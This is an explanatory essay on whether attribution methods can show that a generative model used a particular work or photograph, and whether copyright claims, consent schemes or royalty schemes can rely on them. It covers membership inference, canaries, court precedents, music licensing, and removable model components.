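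Records are the best evidence because they don't depend on how the model behaves. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) points out that the judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) relied entirely on documents and Anthropic's admissions.

Getting the records can be difficult because a US plaintiff can usually demand them only after filing a complaint that is plausible without them. A search may also miss copies that nobody knows to look for, as *The Access–Similarity Lens* (Saha, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains. For example, Marta's photograph might be in the data only as a cropped version that a stranger reposted.

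Without records, she could try membership inference on the finished model. Many of the impressive-looking early results for language models came from a flawed comparison between Wikipedia articles written before 2017, which the models had trained on, and articles written after the start of 2023, which they hadn't. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simple program that looked only at the words, without consulting any model, identified 94.7 percent of the older articles while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the newer ones.

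A fairer comparison used models whose developers had published the order of the training data. Since that order is random, text from before and after a given point differs only in whether the model has trained on it yet. The comparison covered six published tests on five models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, and none of the tests did significantly better than guessing.

Stronger tests compare the model with many others. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models to make such comparisons (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025). Given one text from the training data and one from outside it, their test identified the training text less than 70 percent of the time under typical training conditions. That is better than chance but far too unreliable to support an accusation.

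Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, tested whether a document's use in training can be detected under nearly ideal conditions. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, and randomly chose which document to insert from each of 7,814 similar pairs. They could then compare their model with the original, which had otherwise trained on the same data in the same order. No real claimant would have such a good comparison. Even so, at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, their main test detected only 3.8 percent of new documents inserted once. A refined version detected 8.8 percent.

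Even with a false-positive rate of 1 percent, most accusations can be wrong if few of the tested documents were in the training data. Suppose someone tests 100,000 documents, of which 200 were in the training data. The main test would correctly flag about 8 of the 200 and wrongly flag about 998 of the others, so more than 99 percent of the accusations would be false. An accusation is more likely to be right when the claimant already has good reason to suspect the developer. If half the tested documents were in the training data, 79 percent of the accusations would be right.

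Documents are much easier to detect when they are repeated in the training data. The test caught 79 percent of the scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues inserted eight times, though that figure comes from only about a hundred pairs. Testing many documents together also helps. With 13 matched pairs, they had an 80 percent chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, at a false-positive rate of 5 percent. They needed 87 pairs when they used only an earlier published version of the model for comparison. So a newspaper might be able to prove that a developer used its archive even if it couldn't prove this for any particular article, but someone who wrote one blog post usually couldn't prove that the developer used it.

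### Can anyone know the false-positive rate?

These experiments had known error rates because the researchers knew what was in the training data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, on your data, argue that a claimant can't calculate the rate for a commercial model. For a test $T$ of a model $f$ on an example $x$, the false-positive rate is

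$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D \setminus \{x\})}\,[\,T(f,x) \in S\,]$$

where $D \setminus \{x\}$ is the training data without $x$, and $S$ is the set of results that count as positive. In words, it is how often the test would accuse a developer who had trained the same kind of model without $x$. Measuring it directly means training such models, which requires the secret data, the secret training procedure and a great deal of money.

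Claimants might instead run the test on material that they know the developer didn't use. Newer articles are a poor choice because they differ from older ones, as the Wikipedia comparison showed. Unpublished drafts look more promising, but publishing a work changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random, and might equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because it had trained on reviews, fan fiction and news about him. The test would then wrongly indicate training on the novels, even if the developer had removed every page.

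If a court ordered the developer to hand over everything needed to calculate the error rate of membership inference, it could usually just look up the photograph in the training records. Membership inference is therefore most useful when those records are gone, which is also when its error rate is hardest to establish.

Zhang and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that avoid the problem. One is a *canary*, a random string that the owner hides in her work before publishing it. Suppose she draws it from $N$ equally likely strings. If the model never trained on the canary, nothing about the model depends on which string she drew, so it is equally likely to hold any place when she ranks all $N$ by how probable the model finds them. The chance that it lands in the top $k$ by luck is therefore at most

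$$\frac{k}{N}$$

If a canary is chosen at random from 1,000 possible strings, treating a top-ten rank as evidence of training gives a false-positive rate of at most 1 percent. Establishing that rate doesn't require training another model.

Another kind of evidence is a *watermark*, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports detecting one in 73.4 percent of cases with a 1 percent false-positive rate, for a model with 7 billion weights. A positive result was therefore about 73 times as likely if the developer had used the text. But that was at an injection rate of 10 percent, and hardly any individual could supply a tenth of a model's training data. Canaries and watermarks also must be added before the developer collects the work, so they can't help with a photograph already scraped.

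The remaining option is to make the model reproduce a long passage or a near-copy of a picture, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. A summary of a book isn't enough, because the model could have learned the plot from Wikipedia. This method also works only for the small part of the training data that the model has memorized.

A developer could also try to hide what it used. Ertan and colleagues had other language models paraphrase documents, then trained a model further on the paraphrases. Membership tests became much less accurate, although the meaning of the text had hardly changed. They conclude that such tests are insufficient on their own in a copyright dispute. However, a developer has to copy a text before paraphrasing it, so its records could still show that it used the original.

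### Did it change the model?

Even if the logs show that a developer trained on a photograph, measuring the photograph's effect requires a model trained without it. In the OLMo experiment, inserting a document once made each of its tokens about 2 percent more likely on average. For documents inserted early, at least four fifths of the initial effect had faded by the end of that stage of training. But about nine tenths of the remaining average effect survived the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, so a developer can't assume that this training removes the evidence.

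The same experiment shows how easily someone could mistake why a text became more likely. Scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues had held back from training also became about 4 percent more likely per token, probably because the model had trained on similar papers. Being in the training data added only about another 2 percent. When they compared 13 held-back papers with held-back forum posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9 percent of the time.

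If a model is unusually good at predicting Marta's writing, it may have learned from her neighbours rather than from her. Face searches have a similar weakness, because almost every generated face matches somebody in a large enough collection.

### Does attribution decay refute access?

Evidence about a particular output matters most in copyright cases. Plaintiffs who can't prove copying directly usually try to show that the two works are similar and that the defendant had *access* to the original, meaning a reasonable opportunity to see or copy it. Dai and Gifford write that unattributability "ostensibly provides a refutation of access", which could let developers get around copyright by collecting enough data. In the 2024 version of their paper, they reasoned that a model can generate an unattributable picture without access to any particular training image.

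Whether a defendant had access to a work is a separate question from whether it needed the work. In 1976 a judge found that George Harrison had unconsciously copied "He's So Fine", a hit for the Chiffons, in "My Sweet Lord". If Harrison could have proved that he would have written the same tune without hearing theirs, that would have been good evidence that he hadn't copied it, but he would still have heard it. Similarly, if a developer's logs record that it downloaded a photograph, it had access to the photograph, whatever its model later generates.

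Attribution decay is better suited to a different defence, *independent creation*, which is the claim that a similarity isn't due to copying. Even for that defence, deleting one of several copies of the photograph isn't enough, because copyright protects the work rather than a particular file. A fair test would delete every copy and every adaptation that reproduces protected parts of the photograph. Saha and colleagues define what to remove in this way.

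The defence is also least useful when developers need it most, which is when an output closely copies one photograph, because removing all copies of that photograph would probably change the output. If the output resembles no particular photograph, a copyright claim over it fails for lack of similarity, regardless of access. The defence could help in cases between these extremes, such as when an output resembles a photograph only because many people have photographed the same view from the same place. It does not apply to a claim about the copies that the developer made for training.

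James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, drew a more cautious conclusion from the study. He told MIT that reliable attribution would show whether a similarity came from copying or coincidence, but that attribution will probably fail for interesting models. Courts and technologists will therefore need other ways to assess copying.

Mapmakers have long caught copyists by adding streets that don't exist. Similarly, some of Stable Diffusion's pictures had garbled Getty Images watermarks, which was good evidence that the model had trained on Getty's pictures, but not that it had trained on any particular one.

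### How lawyers misuse extraction studies

Studies of memorization can prove less than lawyers on both sides suggest. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, which Nicholas Carlini co-wrote, recovered 109 training images from Stable Diffusion. In *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, Carlini (2025) warns that such papers look for private information, use prompts designed to expose it, and report only a lower bound on how much a model memorized.

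One court filing used the study to argue that only 109 of 175 million generated pictures were copies. Carlini says the right comparison is 109 out of 350,000, because all the pictures were generated from 350,000 captions. Even that figure is weak evidence about copyright, because a search for copied artworks might have found many more. Getty also cited the study in its own favour, although the researchers had found no copies of Getty's pictures.

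Carlini thinks courts have mostly handled this research well. In a case about GitHub Copilot, a tool that writes software, one of Carlini's studies of language models didn't persuade the judge because it didn't concern the plaintiffs' own code. In the artists' case against Stability AI and others, the judge refused to let the art site DeviantArt use the small number of copies to defeat the claims early. Carlini advises lawyers to gather their own evidence. For Marta, that means testing whether this model can reproduce her photograph rather than citing how often another model reproduced other people's.

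### Access and similarity as games

Some researchers want to replace such arguments with measurements. *GenAI Copyright Evidence with Operational Meaning* (Chien, Saha and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating access and similarity as two games between a plaintiff and a defendant. In 2026, Saha and colleagues developed the idea by assessing similarity in what someone could recover from a model, instead of in the model's outputs.

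In the access game, the defendant flips a coin to decide whether a model's training data will include everything that shares protected expression with the plaintiff's work. The plaintiff gets the model, the work and the rest of the data, and has to guess whether that material was included. An accusation is strong if the plaintiff's method detects most cases of real use and rarely flags a defendant who left the work out.

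In the similarity game, the plaintiff tries to reconstruct the work from the model and succeeds by getting close enough. Someone who already has the whole photograph can "reconstruct" it without the model, so the rules have to limit what the plaintiff knows beforehand to something like a caption.

Saha and colleagues prove that differential privacy limits a plaintiff's success in both games. If $\beta$ is the highest acceptable rate of false accusations, no method can detect real use more often than

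$$e^{\varepsilon}\beta + \delta$$

where $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the protection and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. They then trained Llama 2 and Stable Diffusion further on small collections of texts and pictures. Differential privacy substantially reduced the success of both membership tests and reconstruction, at some cost in quality.

However, their experiments used values of $\varepsilon$ from 5 to 50. With $\varepsilon = 5$ and false accusations limited to 1 percent, the formula gives a limit of about 148 percent, which rules out nothing because it is above 100 percent. The results therefore show only that the models resisted the particular attacks tested.

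The same paper also examines *near access-freeness*, an existing standard that requires a model's outputs to be about as likely as those of a model trained without the work. In the paper's experiments, a method based on this standard gave only marginal protection. The paper also constructs a case in which a model meets the standard but a plaintiff can almost always detect the use of a work and reconstruct it, because each answer reveals a little about the work and the plaintiff can ask many times. This is another reason to doubt that attribution decay refutes access.

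The games would be useful for comparing protective methods before anyone sues, but they have two drawbacks in court. Calculating the error rates requires training models with and without the work, which is the problem Zhang and colleagues identified. And a developer that had trained on the work could still meet the standard for evidence against access if it had hidden the effect well enough. A judge who had seen the download logs would rightly ignore that result.

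### How much is one contribution worth?

Even if Marta proved that her photograph had affected an output, a court would still have to put a value on the effect. Courts have sometimes awarded money when nobody could determine how much of a harm one party had caused.

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Judith Sindell blamed her tumours on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made it to the same formula, and she couldn't find out whose pills her mother had taken. The Supreme Court of California allowed her to sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES sold. Each would owe a percentage of her damages equal to its market share, unless it proved it couldn't have made those pills. Over many such cases, each company would pay for roughly as much harm as it had caused.

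*Paroline v. United States* (2014) concerned a woman known as Amy. Her uncle had abused her as a child, and thousands of people had since traded images of the abuse. Doyle Paroline had pleaded guilty to possessing abuse images, two of which showed her. She asked him for nearly $3.4 million, her total losses from the trade. Those losses would have been about the same without him, so under a strict but-for test he would have owed nothing.

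The US Supreme Court rejected both extremes and held that Paroline should pay an amount reflecting his relative role in causing the victim's losses. It suggested that judges consider how many other offenders there were, how many images of her he had, and whether he had passed them on, using these factors as rough guideposts rather than a formula. In 2018 Congress set a minimum of $3,000 for each offender.

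*Paroline* helps answer the argument that nobody has a claim if no single contribution makes a difference. The Court thought it would be wrong to deny a remedy to someone harmed by many people together just because none of them had caused the harm alone. Both cases also show that courts can use a rough substitute, such as market share, when they can't trace causes exactly.

But Sindell and Amy each had one set of losses and many possible defendants, whereas a model has one developer and millions of people in its data. The courts relaxed the usual rules so that each wrongdoer couldn't escape liability by blaming the others, and a developer has nobody else to blame. Marta may also have no loss at all. Neither case helps her with that, because both divide a victim's losses among defendants rather than a defendant's revenue among claimants.

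Dividing liability by market share also worked in *Sindell* because the pills were interchangeable. A court could similarly divide an award among data subjects by their share of the training pictures, without using influence scores. If it awarded $100 million for the 170 million pictures in Stable Diffusion's second training stage, that would be about 59 cents per picture. But this method would pay as much for a blurred duplicate as for the only photograph of a rare ceremony.

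*Paroline* applies more naturally to abuse survivors. A company that kept and used images of their abuse is one more participant in a trade that has already harmed them, and their losses don't depend on what its model generated. But *Paroline* concerned a law on restitution from convicted criminals, and many US states have rejected *Sindell* or limited it to drugs like DES. A court would have to extend either case before applying it to training data.

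### Would a judge admit an influence score?

In US federal courts, a judge decides whether a jury may hear an expert's evidence, a role that *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (2026) describes as that of a gatekeeper. Under the main case, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the judge considers whether the method is testable and has been tested, whether it has a known or potential error rate, and whether other experts generally accept it. The expert must also have applied the method reliably to the facts of the case, as *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) notes.

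Suppose Marta's expert gives her photograph an influence score for a particular picture. Researchers can test such scores by retraining small models, and some methods do very well. MAGIC predicted the effects of removing data almost perfectly, but it requires the exact training run. A court could order a developer to provide that, and the method might be practical in a dispute about a small model, such as a voice generator that a company fine-tuned on a few actors' recordings. For a large image generator, the expert would have to use a method that takes less computation, and that method's success on small models is weak evidence that it works on a large one.

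The error rate is a bigger obstacle. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) points out that users of methods that follow a model's training can't tell how large the error is in a given run. One cause of error is that the formula may assume a training procedure the developer didn't use. Similarity searches have a measurable false attribution rate, but it varies with the data and tends to rise as the training set grows.

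General acceptance is also doubtful. In *Technological Aspects of Generative AI in the Context of Copyright*, a 2025 briefing for the European Parliament, Brando judged that influence functions and membership inference were still at the proof-of-concept stage for large models. Researchers disagree about whether an influence score should predict the result of full retraining or of a small change to the finished model.

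*Daubert* also requires evidence to fit the question. In the Supreme Court's example, the phase of the moon can help show whether a night was dark, but without further evidence it can't help show whether a full moon made someone behave irrationally. An influence score might help show that a photograph affected an output, but it wouldn't show that the output copied anything protected or that Marta is owed a particular sum.

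A canary would be more likely to be admitted as evidence because its false-positive rate can be calculated with simple arithmetic. But it could prove only that the developer had used the data.

A developer that uses attribution decay as a defence has to meet the same standard. Dai and Gifford can remove a source exactly, but only from ensembles they built for the purpose. In the interview with MIT, Gifford said companies would need to revise their models to show that their outputs don't derive from particular people or works. Until a company does so, its expert would have to persuade the judge that a commercial model behaves like an ensemble trained on about a thousandth as many pictures.

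## Could attribution support consent and payment?

A court has to reconstruct how a finished model used someone's data. A consent and payment scheme could be easier to run, because developers and contributors can agree in advance what counts as use and build the measurement into the model. An agreement can also create claims that the law doesn't recognise. US judges have rejected the theory that every output infringes the copyright in the training data, but a developer can still promise songwriters a share of the revenue from the outputs.

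What such a scheme has to measure depends on the choices people are given. If Marta can only permit or refuse training, a record of the training data is enough. OpenMined's *AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques*, a position paper from 2025, calls this kind of choice *use bundling*, because people have to support everything a model might generate or nothing. Marta might be happy for her photograph to help with a poster for the market but not with an advertisement for a politician she dislikes.

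| What people can decide or receive | What the developer has to know |
|---|---|
| Permit or refuse training | What is in the training data, and who may consent to its use |
| A fee for inclusion | The same, and how many works or pictures each person contributed |
| A share of what each output earns | How much each source influenced the output, and what the output earned |
| Permit some uses and refuse others | What each request is for, and how to generate the output without the people who refused |

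A developer can block a use that everyone objects to, but the problem is harder when some people permit a use and others refuse it. An influence score calculated afterwards doesn't help in that case, because the model has already used the data.

### Royalties for AI music

The most detailed proposal for paying creators according to their work's influence on an output comes from music. In *Computational Copyright*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) call it *Generative Content ID*, after YouTube's Content ID, which recognises copyrighted songs in uploaded videos and directs revenue to their owners. YouTube's system looks for a matching recording, but a generated song may contain nothing to match. The proposal would therefore measure how much less probable the generated song would be if the model hadn't trained on a particular piece.

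The platform would pool its income from subscriptions, advertisements and licences, and credit each generated song according to how much people use it. It would divide that credit among the training pieces by their estimated influence on the song. Influence on a passage is the sum of the influences on its notes, because the logarithm of the passage's probability is also a sum over notes. The platform could therefore calculate shares for eight bars as easily as for a whole song.

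Deng and colleagues tested two variants of influence functions on music models that generate notes rather than audio. One model was trained on 5,000 excerpts of mostly classical piano music, and the other on 28,000 excerpts from pop songs. The better variant had a linear datamodeling score (the rank correlation between its predictions and the results of retraining) of 0.354 for the piano music and 0.410 for pop.

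They call this "reasonably high" and conclude that the scheme is feasible. That seems generous for a number that would determine people's income. MAGIC, which needs the exact training run, scored above 0.95 on the same kind of check. Even a high score doesn't show that the shares are the right size.

Measures of musical similarity did far worse, with correlations between 0.014 and 0.068. They agreed with estimated influence only for the few most influential pieces. Deng and colleagues also found "hidden influencers", pieces that sound unlike a generated song but whose removal from training makes that song less probable. A scheme that paid for resemblance would not pay the composers of these pieces.

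Even perfect attribution scores wouldn't settle how to divide the money. Suppose a song earns €11 and the platform pays the three most influential pieces. It could pay €3.67 for each, or weight them by rank in the ratio 1 : ½ : ⅓, which gives €6, €3 and €2. In a simulation with 500 generated songs, paying only the most influential piece for each song gave 59.6 percent of the money to the top 1 percent of pieces. Their share fell to 2.6 percent when the 500 most influential pieces for each song were paid equally, and to 10.8 percent when those 500 were weighted by rank. Deng and colleagues present this choice as a way for platforms to control inequality, but the people whose income depends on it may not want the platform to choose.

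Another problem is that a few training pieces, often outliers, tend to get high scores for almost every output. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, propose splitting each score into three parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{global} + \text{group} + \text{specific}$$

The global part is a piece's average score over all outputs. The group part is its average score over a cluster of outputs with similar scores, minus the global part. The specific part is the remainder of its score for an individual output. Suppose a recording scores 5 and 3 for two songs in one cluster, and 3 and 1 for two songs in another. Its global part is 3, the average of all four scores. Its average for the first cluster is 4, so its group part there is 1. Its score of 5 for the first song is therefore the sum of a global part of 3, a group part of 1 and a specific part of 1.

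Han and colleagues found global and group influence in all four music models they tested, using every attribution method. A platform could pay for global influence out of subscriptions and for specific influence out of each song's earnings. But if it based payments on the raw attribution scores, someone who contributed an odd recording could earn money from every song on the service, and contributors would soon learn to submit odd recordings.

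### Do working licences pay for influence or resemblance?

STIM, a Swedish society that collects royalties for more than 100,000 songwriters, composers and publishers, launched a collective AI licence in 2025. Songfox, a startup for making covers and AI-generated songs, was the first company to sign, according to CISAC's *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence*. Since June 2026, STIM has required its members' active consent for each work, so a songwriter who does nothing stays out of the licence (STIM, 2026).

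Under STIM's *License for AI services*, developers pay for both training and outputs, and need a new licence each time they retrain a model. STIM divides the training money equally among the licensed works and intends to divide the output money by attribution. If attribution proves unreliable, STIM will instead divide the output money based on how the developer used the works in its training data. STIM calls attribution "relatively new and untested", and initially wants monthly analyses from licensees so that it can evaluate the technology.

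STIM argues that outputs deserve payment because the influence of the original works remains in them. As a copyright claim, this faces the objections that judges raised in *Andersen* and *Kadrey*, but songwriters don't have to overcome those objections to negotiate payment by contract. They can demand a share of the revenue from outputs in exchange for letting the developer copy their music for training, whether or not they would otherwise have any right to the outputs.

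STIM's preferred attribution provider is Sureel. Developers have to integrate its software during training, so the licence can't help musicians collect from companies that trained without it, as *Generating Music, Paying Musicians* points out. The abstract of Sureel's patent describes adding up the influence of each creator's works on the model during training. That measures influence on the model, which still has to be converted into a share of a particular output.

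Sureel's *Attribution on percentage-level accuracy*, a page about generated images, says that the company also analyses each prompt and that its system is "carefully tuned to best match human perception". If the same is true for music, the percentages partly measure resemblance. Musicians may find such percentages easier to accept, since they can hear why they are being paid. But in the tests of Generative Content ID, listeners' judgements followed the similarity measures, which hardly predicted the effect of retraining. Retraining a small model without some of the licensed works would show whether Sureel's percentages measure resemblance or the works' effect on the model.

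It also matters who controls the measurement. STIM's licence requires a neutral third party, but in June 2026 Warner Music Group (2026) announced an agreement to buy Sureel. Warner says Sureel will continue as a standalone platform, but the software used to calculate how much each song earns would still belong to a company that owns a great deal of music.

Other schemes vary in what they measure. The Canadian royalty society SOCAN and the startup Musical AI agreed in July 2026 to combine opt-in consent with reports on which works influenced an output, according to ArtistDirect's *SOCAN Partners with Musical AI to Secure Songwriter Rights in AI-Generated Music* (2026). Water & Music's *How music AI attribution actually works* lists LANDR, Source Audio and Lemonaide among the companies that instead pay people according to their share of the dataset.

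The choice of attribution method could change who gets paid. Sony researchers found that a method that uses the model's internal workings gave very different results from methods that only compare songs (Complete Music Update, *Sony boffins say new tech can reveal what music went into the*, 2026).

### Models that can leave one source out

A developer could avoid estimating influence by building a model from removable parts. Dai and Gifford did this with ensembles, but removing a source also switched off models trained on other sources. *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, November 2026) uses a separate component for each source.

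They start with a finished image generator and never change its weights, $\theta_0$. For each source $g$, such as one artist's portfolio, they train a small set of adjustments, $\Delta\theta_g$, on that source alone. To generate a picture, the software adds the adjustments to the base model:

$$\theta_S = \theta_0 + \sum_{g \in S} w_g \, \Delta\theta_g$$

$S$ is the set of available sources, and the weight $w_g$ depends on how relevant each source is to the prompt. For one part of a prompt, such as a character's name, a source with relevance $r_g$ gets the weight

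$$\frac{r_g}{w_0 + \sum_{h \in S} r_h}$$

where the constant $w_0$ keeps the weights small if no source fits. A source's final weight is the largest it gets for any part of the prompt. Suppose that two artists have relevances of 4 and 3 for a request to paint a mountain, and $w_0$ is 1. Their weights are 0.5 and 0.375. If the first artist withdraws, the second artist's weight rises to 0.75.

Murata and colleagues prove that deleting a component gives exactly the same pictures as rebuilding the model without that source, under three conditions:

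- Everything the sources share, including the base model and the settings, stays the same whichever sources take part.
- Each component depends only on its own source's data.
- The software combines the components by a fixed rule that uses nothing from the sources that have left.

The last condition rules out a common design in which another network, trained on all the sources, chooses which components to use. That network would still reflect a source after its component was removed. When Murata and colleagues tried such a design, removal was no longer exact. With their own method, every removal they checked produced a model that matched the rebuilt one bit for bit.

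The picture-quality test used four virtual artists and five invented characters. Each prompt named a character and described a subject that two of the artists covered, so a good picture needed both the character and a suitable style. The best version of the method used both sources in 64 percent of pictures. Earlier methods that also allow exact removal did so in at most 26 percent, and a single component trained on all the sources together did so in 21 percent. So exact removal need not make the pictures worse, although more than a third of them still lacked the character or the style.

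Exact removal doesn't solve the problem of redundant sources. When Murata and colleagues added a near-duplicate of a character, the character disappeared from the picture only when they removed both versions. Their method makes it practical to test every combination of a few sources, which calculating a Shapley value requires. But they could move credit from one artist to another by changing how sharply the weights favour the more relevant one. A platform that paid by Shapley value could therefore reduce an artist's income by adjusting that setting.

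The method can't be applied to an existing model trained on everything at once, and it doesn't cover the base model's own training data. Marta's photograph would most likely be in that data, along with millions of others. Giving each person pictured a component would be impractical and could be bad for their privacy, because a component trained only on pictures of Marta might well learn to draw her.

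### Choosing which outputs to support

OpenMined proposes going further with *attribution-based control*, in which data owners decide which outputs their data supports and users decide which sources to rely on. Ordinary training makes this impossible because it adds everyone's contributions together, and a total of 7 could come from 1 and 6 or from 2 and 5.

OpenMined proposes keeping widely shared knowledge, such as grammar, in ordinary model weights and storing knowledge specific to each source separately. One existing method is *retrieval*, in which a model looks up documents in an outside database while it answers. An owner can then allow a document to be used in one answer and withhold it from another. Ideally, the data would stay on servers the owners control, and cryptography would enforce their choices.

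The proposal assumes that networks can separate common from source-specific information, that the specific part can be divided by source, and that the parts can be combined efficiently. OpenMined says all three assumptions still need testing. Retrieval makes the first fairly plausible for facts in text. It is less clear how to divide up what a model has learned about faces or light.

A hospital or a newspaper could use such a system because it has staff, servers and information that few others hold. Marta has none of these. A model learns mostly common knowledge from her photograph, such as how people stand behind a stall. OpenMined argues that attribution matters less for common knowledge because "nobody owns English grammar". By the same reasoning, she would have no control over most of what her photograph taught the model.

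### What attribution costs

Published estimates of the cost vary enormously, partly because the tasks differ.

| Reported by | Task | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Complete Music Update | Trace one generated song to 115,000 training tracks by unlearning the song | About five hours on eight top-end chips, or $250 |
| Murata and colleagues | Trace one picture to 16 styles by unlearning the picture | 29.3 minutes |
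| Murata and colleagues | The same task with GUDA, which unlearns each style once | About 18 seconds, after more than seven hours of preparation |
| *LoRIF* | Compare 1,000 texts with 233,000 training examples | 7 seconds, after processing all the examples once |

The 29.3 minutes covered only 20 training pictures per style. Using all 400 would take nearly ten hours for each generated picture. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) reports run times of up to a day on one chip for 20 pictures.

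A music service whose customers pay a few dollars a month can't spend $250 tracing each song. It could instead trace a random sample and divide the month's revenue among musicians according to their average influence on the sampled songs. Tracing a thousand songs would cost $250,000, however many the service generated. Sampling would work for regular payments to musicians, but the service still wouldn't know whose work influenced a particular song outside the sample.

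*LoRIF* shows that scoring each output can take almost no computation once the preparation is done, and it reports a test on a model with 70 billion weights. The test covered 3.8 million fine-tuning examples but not the far larger data from the first round of training. The scores are also still estimates, and producing them faster is little help if thousands of people are paid the wrong amounts.

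### Opt-outs, flat fees and levies

Other schemes avoid these costs by not measuring influence. An *opt-out* lets people exclude their data, and a developer can honour it by filtering the dataset before training. Creative Commons, the organisation behind the best-known licences for free sharing, is developing signals that let people state when and how AI developers may use their work. These signals make it harder for a developer to claim not to know what the owner wanted, but they work only if developers respect them.

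Opting out after training is much harder. *No Encore* (2025) describes attempts to make a music generator unlearn part of its training data. The researchers had to stop after a limited number of steps because going further drastically damaged the model. For most existing models, opting out late can therefore only keep the data out of the next version.

A *flat fee* pays everyone for inclusion, as STIM does with its training money. It is cheap to administer, and nobody loses income because someone else contributed something similar. It also suits a claim about training better than an influence score does, because the developer copied every work, whether or not the copy proved useful. The main drawback is that equal payment per work rewards quantity. A contributor could earn more by cutting one long recording into ten, or by filling a catalogue with generated songs, unless the scheme prohibited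 this.

A *levy* charges developers regardless of whose work they used. Many European countries already charge one on blank discs, phones or other storage devices to compensate for private copying. Han and colleagues cite legal scholars who propose a general payment from AI providers, or a lump sum based on their revenue. Attribution decay doesn't reduce what a developer owes under a levy, because the amount doesn't depend on any one person's influence. But someone still has to decide who gets the money. European authors' societies want payment for works that influenced an output, but they haven't yet specified what would establish that influence.

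### Paying people who are only depicted

All the working schemes above serve people who make things. Musicians, for example, have titles registered in databases and collecting societies that hold their bank details, but Marta has no registered titles and no such society.

Payment by influence suits her worst, because her share of almost any output would be close to zero and calculating it could cost more than the output earned. To pay her at all, the developer would have to find out who she is. For most people in the data, that would mean running face recognition on every photograph and keeping a register of the results, which would be a far greater intrusion than training an image generator. A flat fee would also require identifying people, and few would want that if they received something like the 59 cents per picture in the earlier example.

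An opt-out doesn't require the developer to identify everyone, but it has the same weakness as the legal right to object, since Marta may never learn that her photograph is in a training set. STIM's rule, which treats silence as refusal, would protect her much better. Applied to photographs, it would require consent from the photographer and from anyone recognisable in the picture. Developers could still use stock photographs whose subjects had agreed to AI training, but they would lose most snapshots from the web. Their models might then get worse at depicting places like Recife, where fewer people pose for stock agencies. The views of people in Recife, whom nobody has asked, should partly determine whether that loss is acceptable.

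A levy is the only form of payment here that could benefit Marta without anyone identifying her. The money could fund services that anyone in her position might need, such as help getting photographs removed or legal aid for people depicted in deepfakes. A levy would suit people who don't mind the use of their pictures but think companies should give something back, though it would do nothing for those who would have refused to let their pictures be used.

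Attribution is more promising for small groups with an institution to represent them. A First Nations people could license an archive of photographs to a developer as one source with its own model component, and withdraw that component if the developer broke the terms. The developer could then show exactly what the model generates without the archive. This would work only if the base model had not already been trained on copies of the same photographs from the web.
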